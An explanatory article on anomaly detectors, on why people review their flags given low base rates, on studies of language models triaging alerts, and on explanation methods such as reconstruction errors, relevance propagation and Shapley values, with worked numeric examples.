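# Using explanations to check what an anomaly detector flags and to find the clues it should not use

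## What an anomaly detector does and what its flags mean

Anomaly detection uses statistical or machine-learning methods to find items that differ markedly from the rest of a dataset. Banks use it to look for stolen cards, network operators to spot intruders, and manufacturers to find damaged products. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". An anomaly detector is a program that usually learns what is normal from the data and scores items by how far they depart from it. In most cases, it learns this without labelled examples of what it is meant to find.

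Ruff and colleagues point out that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the few that do rarely cover all the ways an item can be odd. Developers therefore model the ordinary items, which are plentiful, and treat any item that fits the model badly as suspect. The detector gives each item a score. Someone then has to work out what the score means for that item, and an explanation of how the detector computed it may help.

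### Score, threshold and flag

Suppose a bank's detector looks at three features of every card payment, which are the amount, the hour and the country of the shop. (A feature is one column of a record; in a photograph, each pixel is a feature.) A payment of €1,400 arrives at three in the morning from a shop abroad. Among past payments, one in 500 was that large, one in 100 fell at that hour and one in 50 went to that country. If the detector treats the three features as independent, which they are not in real payments, it multiplies these probabilities and gets 1 in 2.5 million. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 14.7. For a €30 lunch in the customer's home country, the same calculation might give 1.9. These numbers are called anomaly scores, and a higher score means a more unusual item.

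The bank also needs a threshold, say 12. Any payment that scores above it gets a flag, also called an alert, which marks the payment for human review. An analyst investigates flagged payments and decides what to do about them, such as blocking the card, ringing the customer or letting the payment through.

The mathematics doesn't require a threshold of 12. People commonly decide what share of ordinary items they will accept flagging by mistake, then set the threshold at the score that only that share of past items exceeds. Ruff and colleagues give medical diagnosis and fraud detection as settings where a miss is so serious that many false alarms may be acceptable. In continuous monitoring, the same false alarm rate could produce more alarms than staff can check.

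A flag can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. Take 100,000 payments of which 100 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all items that really are of the kind sought, is then 0.1%. Imagine that the detector flags 500 payments:

| | Fraudulent | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 true positives | 440 false positives |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 99,460 true negatives |

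Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases, which here is 60 out of 500, or 12%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, which is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Many studies also report the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the detector flags. Here it is 440 out of 99,900, or 0.44%, which makes the detector look far better than its precision does.

If the bank raises the threshold, it might get 100 flags, of which 40 are fraud. Precision rises to 40%, but recall falls to 40%, and 60 frauds pass without review. A false negative is any item of the kind sought that the detector fails to flag or the analyst wrongly clears. If the analyst clears 10 of the 60 frauds flagged at the original threshold, the recall of detector and analyst together is 50%.

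### Three families of detector

The bank's counting method is a crude version of one of three common designs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) sorts detectors into density-based, reconstruction-based and boundary-based models. A later survey, *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), uses much the same division and adds a group for other methods. Below, $x$ is the item and $o(x)$ is its anomaly score.

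A density-based detector estimates how probable each kind of item is under the normal data and takes the negative logarithm:

$$o(x) = -\log p(x)$$

An item scores high if items like it are rare. One standard way to estimate the density $p$ is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every past item and adds the bumps up, so the density is low at a new item far from all of them. Kauffmann and colleagues show that the resulting score behaves like a softened minimum of the squared distances from the new item to the past ones. The method works well with a few features but less well with more, because the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features.

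Reconstruction-based detectors commonly use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an item into a short code and then rebuilds the item from the code. If $r(x)$ is the rebuilt copy, the score is the squared distance between the item and the copy:

$$o(x) = \|x - r(x)\|^2$$

An item scores high if the network copies it badly. For a photograph, the score is the sum of the squared differences between each pixel in the original and the same pixel in the copy. Developers train the network on mostly normal items, so it becomes good at reproducing what those items have in common. The network has to compress each item because without that restriction it could copy every item perfectly, and all of them, damaged or not, would score zero. Even with compression, some anomalies are easy to copy, and the detector misses them.

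A boundary-based detector draws an envelope around the normal items. In its deep-learning form, a neural network $\phi$ converts each item into a new list of numbers, a point in what researchers call feature space, and training pulls the points for normal items towards a centre $c$. The score is the squared distance from that centre:

$$o(x) = \|\phi(x) - c\|^2$$

The network maps each item to a point, and an item scores high if its point is far from $c$, the centre around which the normal items gather. The threshold is the squared radius of a sphere around $c$. Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) set the centre at zero, so $c$ drops out of their formula. This method requires less from the data than estimating a density, because only the edge of the normal region has to be right. But a network that mapped every item to the centre would meet the training goal perfectly and detect nothing, so designers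 have to add constraints that prevent this.

The three formulas measure how far an item departs from past items, from a copy and from a centre, respectively. None of them contains a term for fraud, damage or disease. Each also reduces the departure to one number, which doesn't show whether the amount, the hour or the country made a payment unusual.

### Anomaly detectors and risk-scoring models

A bank with thousands of confirmed frauds on file can instead train a risk-scoring model, a program that learns from past payments labelled "fraud" or "not fraud" and then scores new ones. Ruff and colleagues hold that learning from fully labelled, representative data is classification, and not "an anomaly detection problem in the strict sense". Developers sometimes mix the two approaches by adding a few known anomalies to a large unlabelled collection to improve a detector.

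Anomaly scores and fraud risk scores can look identical to an analyst, since both come with a threshold and a queue of flags. But a risk score measures how closely a transaction resembles past fraud, while an anomaly score measures how far it is from the ordinary. For example, thieves sometimes test a stolen card with a very small purchase. An anomaly detector may give that purchase a low score, while a model trained on such cases can score it high. If a customer buys a grand piano, the anomaly score may well be high and the risk score low.

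The distinction matters for the evidence because many experiments on analysts used risk-scoring models. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a deployed payment-fraud model, a variant of a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Three professional analysts decided on payments whose scores fell in a middle "review band", where the model was least certain. A follow-up experiment, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), again gave three professional analysts a fraud score from a trained model. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) was further from the real task. In its first experiment, 102 undergraduates checked "alerts" from a random forest that used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000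 a year.

The best-known public controversies also mostly concern risk scoring. In 2017 the city of Rotterdam deployed a welfare-fraud model built by the consulting firm Accenture, with age, gender and Dutch language ability among its inputs, according to an investigation on the site of the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The model was trained on 12,707 previous investigations and scored roughly 30,000 people, according to another article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes how the model reduced hundreds of details about each recipient to one fraud risk score. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used an even cruder tool, the "fraudescorekaart", which Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found to consist of a spreadsheet and a script.

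The experiments on how people handle a score with reasons attached apply only partly to anomaly detectors. Jesus and colleagues showed their analysts the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. An anomaly score could be displayed the same way, so findings about decision time, or about whether analysts rely on the score, are a reasonable guide. The accuracy figures are a weaker guide, because half the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, all were borderline, and the score predicted fraud, which an anomaly score does not.

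In the public cases, a model trained on past investigations can reproduce the habits of the officials who chose whom to investigate. An anomaly detector without labels has no such record to learn from, but it can produce the same result because belonging to a small group is itself unusual. If the bank's formula included nationality, a nationality held by 1% of customers would add 4.6 to each of their scores, however they behaved.

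### What an explanation is, and its two uses

An explanation is information about why the detector gave an item its score. One that divides the score among the item's features is called a feature attribution. The night-time payment's score is easy to divide because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum. The amount contributes 6.2, the hour 4.6 and the country 3.9, for a total of 14.7. A neural network's score is harder to divide and requires special methods. Some researchers now build the explanation into the detector, as *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) does for tables of data.

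An explanation can also be wrong about the detector. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to catch fraud but whose system detects unprecedentedly high payments and payments from new locations. An explanation method might then report that a payment was flagged because it happened at midnight. That reason differs from the detector's criterion, which itself differs from the bank's aim. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the detector actually computes.

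A detection clue is a property of the item that affects its score. In the bank's example, the country is one. If the same payment had gone to a shop at home, the country would have contributed 0.1 instead of 3.9, the total would have been 10.9, and the detector would not have flagged the payment. A clue is undesirable if it is irrelevant to what the detector is meant to find, like noise in a photograph, or if it is not an acceptable reason for suspicion. Many uses of protected attributes are unacceptable in this way. These attributes are characteristics, such as ethnic origin or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Nationality counts as one here, though its legal status varies. Removing the attribute from the data may not be enough, because a permitted feature can carry much of the same information and so act as a proxy, as a foreign bank account does for nationality. Biometric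 features, which are measurable properties of a person's body or behaviour such as face, voice or gaze, raise both problems, because they may be irrelevant to the matter under investigation and may also reveal a protected attribute.

*Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) distinguishes explanations of why a specific point was unusual from explanations of a model's overall logic. An analyst reviewing one flagged payment needs the first kind, to know whether to look at the amount, the hour or the shop. A developer or auditor wants to know what the detector relies on across thousands of items. An explanation of one flag that ranks the country near the top can't show this, because the country may have mattered only in that case.

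The fault an auditor looks for is often called the Clever Hans effect, in which a detector's output is correct but rests on the wrong clue. The name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the effect because the answers are right. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined a detector of manufacturing defects that missed only 4% of defective items in the test images. Explanations traced part of its scores to fine-grained detail in irrelevant background pixels. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing the images, which smoothed that detail away, the scores dropped and the detector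 missed 26% of defective items.

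## Why a person has to check flagged items

In most organisations, an analyst decides whether a flagged item is harmful. Some of the reasons for this are much stronger than others. Researchers have begun to test language models that close alerts without an analyst.

### Unusual items are often harmless

In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) describe a computer user who copies and prints an unusually large amount. A detector that looks for employees stealing data would correctly identify this user as a statistical outlier, but the user has a harmless reason. Siddiqui and colleagues call this a "gap between statistics and semantics", and it is why analysts investigate outliers before anyone acts on them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had already described a "semantic gap" in a 2010 paper on network intrusion detection, meaning the difference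 between a detector's results and what they mean to the people who run the network.

Whether the flagged printing is a problem depends on facts outside the data, such as the user's job or a deadline that week. Estimating more exactly how rare such printing is wouldn't help, because the detector would still flag the same user, with more confidence.

Security teams constantly get alarms about legitimate activity. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. The practitioners distinguished false alarms, where no security event took place, from "benign triggers", where the tool correctly matched a pattern but the activity was legitimate. One practitioner had a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database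 command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The team couldn't switch off the rule because it was there to catch real attacks.

That alarm came from a signature, a hand-written pattern that describes a known kind of attack. Only two of the 20 people surveyed used tools based on machine learning, so the study is mostly about signatures. The problem is probably worse for anomaly detectors, because they work without a description of an attack.

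The argument for having a person check flagged items is weaker where nearly every departure from normal is a fault. On a line that fills identical bottles, a machine can throw out any bottle that looks odd, since wasting a good one costs a few cents. Freezing a customer's account by mistake harms the customer much more.

### When real cases are rare, most flags are false

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and only 1% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%.

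If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

With $b$ this small, $f$ affects precision far more than $r$ does. Catching every fraud would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 15.3%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works this out for computer intrusions. The fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate when estimating such probabilities by intuition. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector flags all 20 of those records and raises false alarms on 1 in 100,000 of the others, two thirds of its alarms are real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are.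 Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach 1 in 100,000 and still catch most intrusions. He also believed that someone who sees mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore all of them. He acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on their exact values.

Fraud can be rarer than 0.1%. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, uses central bank data in which accepted fraud claims amount to 0.0056% of transfers. At that base rate, the bank's detector would raise roughly 10,050 flags, of which about 50 would be frauds, a precision of 0.5%. The true base rate is presumably higher, because many victims never report a fraud.

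Now add an analyst who reviews all 10,890 flags in the first example, recognises 80% of the real cases and clears 95% of the false ones:

| | Detector alone | Detector and analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 900 | 720 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 280 |
| Honest payments stopped | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 59% |
| Recall | 90% | 72% |

The analyst spares about 9,500 honest customers a blocked payment. The detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.06% to reach the same precision alone without losing recall. But the analyst also mistakenly clears 180 frauds that the detector had found, more than the 100 the detector missed. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the whole system's misses include both the detector's and the analyst's, and that an item may have thousands of features, so an analyst can look at a real anomaly and fail to see what is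 wrong with it.

The calculation treats the analyst's 80% as fixed, but that figure may well fall as the queue grows. Checking 10,890 flags at five minutes each takes about 900 hours. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's new malware detector had flagged the intrusion and that the security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

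When the events a detector looks for are rare, it needs a very low false positive rate to be precise, but this is achievable. If several weak and partly independent signals point to the same event, a program can combine them and flag only the events on which they agree. Roelofs (2024) tested such a model at only one company, which had more than 50,000 employees, but the model found all 592 attacks with two false positives.

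### How many alerts analysts receive

Alahmadi and colleagues took the 99% in their study's title from one lead analyst's estimate, and they attribute most of it to benign triggers. Other practitioners' numbers varied widely. One survey respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found one in 50 of every 200.

A count from logs is better evidence than recollection. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 115 million network alerts that a working security operations centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack, while 49% were benign triggers and 27% were failed attacks.

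The false positive share at that centre was 99.99% only if failed attacks count as false positives, and otherwise it was much lower. The tool correctly flagged these attacks, but they compromised nothing. Different definitions may also partly explain why the industry reports cited in *CORTEX* (2025) put false positives at only 40–45% of company alerts. One of those reports comes from a security vendor, Orca Security. The log counts deserve more weight, although they describe a single centre.

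Developers of new systems for money-laundering control have published figures on how many flags are false. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the baseline of conventional monitoring rules caught 78% of suspicious cases with a precision of 18%, so more than four in five flags were false. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports a month of live use of a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. The share of worthwhile alerts rose from 61% under the old rules to 89% under the new system. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, but wasted investigations fell from roughly 82 a month to 33. One month is a short trial, and the developers did the counting themselves. Still, 61% is far from "almost all false", and three full-time analysts can read 302 alerts a month properly.

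Analysts may not review every flag in time. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night, and if nobody has decided by then, the transfer goes through. In one simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, 52% of alerts expired before anyone decided. When they moved the same number of staff hours to the times of day when alerts arrive, 2% expired.

### Context, and what happens when normal changes

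Analysts also know things that are missing from the detector's data. For *PIXAL*, Montambault, Brumar and colleagues (2022) interviewed six professional data analysts, five at a car insurer and one in health care, about how they work with anomaly detectors. The analysts complained that the algorithms lack domain knowledge, so a flag can be accurate by the algorithm's standard and still inappropriate in context. None of the six felt comfortable reporting a detector's results without inspecting them first. The sample is small, and the analysts described their habits without measuring how many errors the inspection caught.

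What counts as normal also changes. A team in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues saw a huge and unfamiliar volume of ICMP traffic, the short messages that devices use to test connections and report errors. The networking staff at the next desks could not explain it. The team later found out that someone had installed a new security tool on the network without telling them. A detector trained on the previous month's traffic would have flagged those messages too, and kept flagging them until someone retrained it. But if an intruder is active during the new training period, the detector learns the intrusion as normal.

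In this story, the analysts lacked context just as the detector did, but they could ask questions until they had an answer. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks often have even less context, since a customer with classified systems may never let them see a network diagram. If an organisation records its planned changes, staff roles and maintenance work, a program could look up some of the answers too, so this reason for using a person gets weaker as the records get better.

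### Letting language models close alerts

A language model connected to search tools can now do some of the work of investigating an alert by querying the logs, reading the results and returning a verdict with reasons. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tests this with an alert consisting only of the words "Suspicious behaviour", as an anomaly-based intrusion detector might issue. In the paper's workflow, the model chose from a set of prepared database queries, searched the logs for keywords, summarised what it had found and then decided whether the activity was malicious. It could also return "uncertain" or go back once for more evidence. Its verdicts were significantly more accurate than those of the same model without the workflow. The logs covered only two half-hour periods on one web server, so the test shows that the method can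 work but not how often it would fail in a busy security centre.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 25 security incidents and 135 alerts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 clearly outperformed their predecessors, especially on the more complex tasks, but the researchers still saw a lot of room for improvement.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, object that the alerts in that benchmark come with a selected recording of network traffic, so a model doesn't have to work out what evidence to look for. For their own benchmark, they replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company, including a multi-stage attack, and took 1,247 alerts, 225 of which were part of the attack. A model received one alert at a time and had to search the rest of the data itself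 before dismissing the alert or passing it to an analyst.

Researchers tested five common ways of organising an alert investigation, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest design, in which the model makes a few searches and answers in one pass, did best, but it still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst design dismissed 70.2%. Many of the wrong dismissals came from searches that returned nothing. In a design where each search result guides the next step, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. In effect, it treated a lack of search results as evidence that there was no attack. Asking the model to review its own verdict made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones.

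Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to avoid these faults. One copy of the model gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides between them or orders more searches. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, at a cost of about 11 cents an alert. The poor results of the five earlier designs are therefore weak evidence of what language models can do in general.

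The 3.1% should also be read with caution, because AIDA's designers ran the test themselves and the data come from one family of simulated networks. The base rate matters as much for a program that reviews flags as for the one that raises them, and 18% of the alerts in this sample were attacks. AIDA wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, two or three alerts would concern a successful attack on a day with 24,000 alerts. If AIDA's error rate were the same there, it would send analysts about 280 others. This comparison is rough, because the benchmark counts mere scanning as an attack. The analysts' queue would shrink by nearly 99%, but almost everything left in it would still be harmless, and someone would still have to find the alerts that were not.

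Banks face a similar choice when they screen customers against sanctions lists. The screening program raises an alert if a customer's name resembles a listed one, and a junior analyst then compares dates of birth and spellings. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) had three language models do the analyst's job for 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of whom were listed people under varied spellings. He registered his hypotheses and tests before the main run. A simple rule, which cleared customers only if their date of birth conflicted with the list, sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to a senior investigator, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9.

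The models also cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people who had raised an alert. This passed the registered safety test because the rule seemed to miss about as many. Huyut then found that a faulty step had given 21 of the listed people in his data dates of birth that really did conflict with the list. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, and none of the models passed the test. He concluded that banks could use such models only after a fixed date check, and only if every doubt about a name goes to a person. The largest losses came earlier, when the screening program raised no alert for 31% of the listed people whose Arabic names were in Turkish spelling, so neither a person nor a model could review those cases.

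Language models do poorly on their own in money-laundering control. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* found that a language model alone was worse than classical machine-learning models at picking out suspicious alerts, although a fuller system that retrieves evidence for the language model beat the classical models. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) reports that language models flag too many transactions as laundering in synthetic data, and concludes that the results do not support using them on their own.

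Neither Tsegai and colleagues nor Huyut compared the models with working analysts, so their results can't show that a person would have missed fewer cases. The analyst in the worked example above missed 20%, and real analysts may miss some too. A better reason to keep people involved is that a model can repeat the same error. One of Huyut's models tended to treat a changed word order or a typing error as a different name. A bank that relied on it would risk making that mistake with every such customer, and a listed person who found out could exploit it. Closed alerts may also get no further review, so the bank might never notice. Even where software closes most alerts, it makes sense for a person to check a random sample of the ones it closes.

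### What the law requires

The law sometimes requires a person to be involved, however accurate the software is. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 is unlikely to cover placing a payment in a review queue, but it very probably covers stopping someone's benefits because of a score without anyone looking at the file.

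In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case (C-203/22) in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that an organisation might explain how far different data would have changed the result.

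The EU's AI Act adds duties, not yet in effect, for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interpret its output, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits, but its entry on creditworthiness excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A bank's payment-fraud detector will therefore usually fall outside both articles, though the GDPR still applies to it.

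Banks will have a more specific duty from July 2027, when the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation starts to apply. According to Huyut's summary of Article 76(5), a bank may automate decisions about whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or how closely to examine one, only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human intervention". The customer can also obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. These decisions include dropping a customer because of an alert but not closing a single alert, so the regulation may allow software to clear obvious false positives. For the intervention to be meaningful, the analyst must be able to disagree with the software, and an analyst who has a few minutes and sees only a score of 14.7 has little basis for doing so.

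## Computing an explanation and checking that it is faithful

The bank's score of 14.7 split into three terms only because the detector treated the features as independent. In most data, the features depend on each other. A detector that has learned these dependencies can flag an item even when each of its values is ordinary on its own, and some explanation methods miss the reason.

### Two ordinary values that make an unusual pair

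Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors whose readings usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An engineer standardises the readings by subtracting each sensor's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so 0 is an average reading and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The first sensor then shows 1.5 and the second shows −1.5. About 13% of normal readings are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average, so neither sensor looks wrong by itself.

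The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average while allowing for the way the features vary together. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, it is

$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

For the readings 1.5 and −1.5, this gives a score of 8.55 / 0.19 = 45. If both sensors had shown 1.5, the score would have been 2.4. A detector with a threshold of 9 would flag the pair 1.5 and −1.5. If the readings follow a Gaussian distribution, only about 1% of normal pairs score above that threshold.

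Explaining the score one feature at a time gives 2.25 for each sensor and misses the cause. A joint explanation also accounts for what the first reading implies about the second. When the first sensor shows 1.5, the second should show about 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Its actual reading is 2.85 lower than expected, or 6.5 standard deviations. The score of 45 therefore consists of 2.25 for the first reading alone and 42.75 for the mismatch. Starting from the second sensor gives the same two numbers, so the 42.75 is due to the two readings together, and explanation methods differ mainly in how they divide it between the sensors.

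### One term per feature, and why autoencoder errors mislead

The explanation that takes the least computation uses terms the detector has already computed. An autoencoder's score has one term for each feature, the squared difference $(x_i - r_i(x))^2$ between the feature's value and its reconstruction. The analyst sees the features ranked by this error or, for a photograph, a map of the pixels that the network reconstructed badly. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) uses these errors to locate faults. If the total error passes the threshold, the program lists the sensors with the largest errors, and a look-up table gives the part of the cooling system they belong to. Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching (TCCM), a newer neural detector for tabular data, also supplies its own explanation, because its score is the length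 of a vector with one component for each feature.

But the feature with the largest error may have a normal value. All the features share the autoencoder's short code, so a bad value in one distorts the copies of the others. Suppose an autoencoder for the two sensors stores only the average of their readings and uses it as the copy of both. The second sensor breaks and shows 3, while the first correctly shows 0. The stored average is 1.5, so both sensors get a squared error of 2.25. The total of 4.5 is 45 times the average for a normal pair, so the detector flags the pair, but the explanation doesn't show which sensor is broken.

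The working sensor can even have a larger error than the broken one. If the code gives the broken sensor a weight of 0.8 and the working one 0.6, the code is 2.4 and the copies are 1.92 and 1.44. The squared error is then 1.2 for the broken sensor and 2.1 for the working one.

Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, measured how often this happens with principal component analysis, a linear method that compresses and rebuilds data much as an autoencoder does. The data were 11 specifications of cars, such as price, weight and engine size. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one value with the highest value of that feature in the test data and checked whether that feature had the largest reconstruction error. It did in only 32% of trials. In one trial, Takeishi altered the car's weight, but engine size had the largest error.

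A related problem occurs with photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) show a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, which the autoencoder reproduced more accurately than the normal fine detail at the bottle's edge. The error map therefore highlighted the edge. The map was faithful, because the score came from the edge, but it would have sent an inspector to the wrong place.

Errors for single features are a reasonable choice when the features are nearly independent or when the analyst needs a quick first look. If features are strongly correlated, the analyst should also check those that normally vary with the feature with the largest error.

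### Passing the score back through the network

A deep one-class detector's score also splits into one term per coordinate, but the coordinates belong to the network's feature space and mean nothing to an analyst, so a further step is needed to get from them to pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation does this by starting with the score and handing it down, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed to its input:

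$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ is the share that neuron $j$ has received.

Kauffmann and colleagues applied this to all three families of detector by rewriting each as a small network that extracts features, computes distances and then pools them into one score.

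For a kernel density detector, the method first divides the score among the past items $x_j$, with the largest shares going to those nearest to the flagged item. It then splits each distance by feature:

$$R_i = \sum_j c_j\,(x_i - x_{j,i})^2$$

The weight $c_j$ depends on the share that past item $j$ received. In the sensor example, the normal pairs nearest to (1.5, −1.5) lie around (0, 0), so each sensor receives about half the score.

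For an autoencoder, the method treats the copy as fixed, which gives $R_i = (x_i - r_i(x))^2$. This is the error map again, with the same weakness. For a deep one-class detector, the score splits into the squared coordinates $\phi_k(x)^2$, which the standard rule above passes down to the pixels.

The analyst sees a heat map laid over the photograph. The method needs only one backward pass through the model and no sample of the input data, which makes it much faster than methods that rescore many altered copies of the item. It suits images and other data with thousands of features, but it requires access to the detector's internals, which a company that buys its detector from a vendor may not have.

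### Shapley values and the reference for "normal"

Shapley values need only the detector's scores. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here, the players are the features and the winnings are the anomaly score. The method starts from a reference item, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each switch. The result depends on the order of the switches, so a feature's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

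$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the item's score and the reference score. Calculating them exactly requires $2^n$ scores, more than a million for 20 features, so the widely used SHAP software estimates them from a sample of feature sets or uses faster methods that each work for one type of model.

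A detector can't usually score an item with missing features, so someone has to decide what takes their place. One option is a fixed reference, such as the average of each feature. Another is to fill the gaps with values that normally accompany the features that are present. The table applies both to the Mahalanobis score of the two sensors, for the mismatched pair and for the broken sensor:

| Explanation | Readings 1.5 and −1.5 | Readings 0 and 3 |
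|---|---|---|
| Squared value of each reading | 2.25 and 2.25 | 0 and 9 |
| Squared error of the simple autoencoder | 2.25 and 2.25 | 2.25 and 2.25 |
| Shapley values, average as reference | 22.5 and 22.5 | 0 and 47.4 |
| Shapley values, gaps filled from the other reading | 21.5 and 21.5 | 18.2 and 27.2 |

For the mismatched pair, both versions show that both sensors matter a lot. They don't show that the combination is the problem, because two unrelated sensors that were each far too hot or too cold could produce the same bars. For the broken sensor, the versions differ. The first sensor's reading is exactly average, so comparing it with the average gives it a score of 0. Filling the gaps from the other reading gives it 18.2, because a reading of 0 is strange when the other sensor shows 3. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, so an analyst can't interpret the bars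 without knowing which reference the software used.

The choice of reference changes the explanation even for a model that simply adds up its inputs. A feature with the value 3 contributes 3 when the reference is zero, but about −2 when the reference is a set of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses two references of this kind to show that the same input can get drastically different SHAP values. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that the choice of reference matters a great deal when features are strongly correlated, as they often are in anomaly detection.

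Several researchers have designed references for anomalies in particular. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compares each anomaly with the data points most similar to it, so a reading from one context is not judged against the average of all of them. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, let the detector find the reference. They hold the features in $S$ fixed and adjust the others until the anomaly score is as low as possible without moving far from the original item:

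$$v(S) = \min_{y \text{ near } x,\; y_S = x_S} o(y)$$

With the first sensor fixed at 1.5, the second moves from −1.5 to about 1.35 and the score falls to 2.25. The reference then depends on both the item and the features in $S$, and nobody has to keep the training data.

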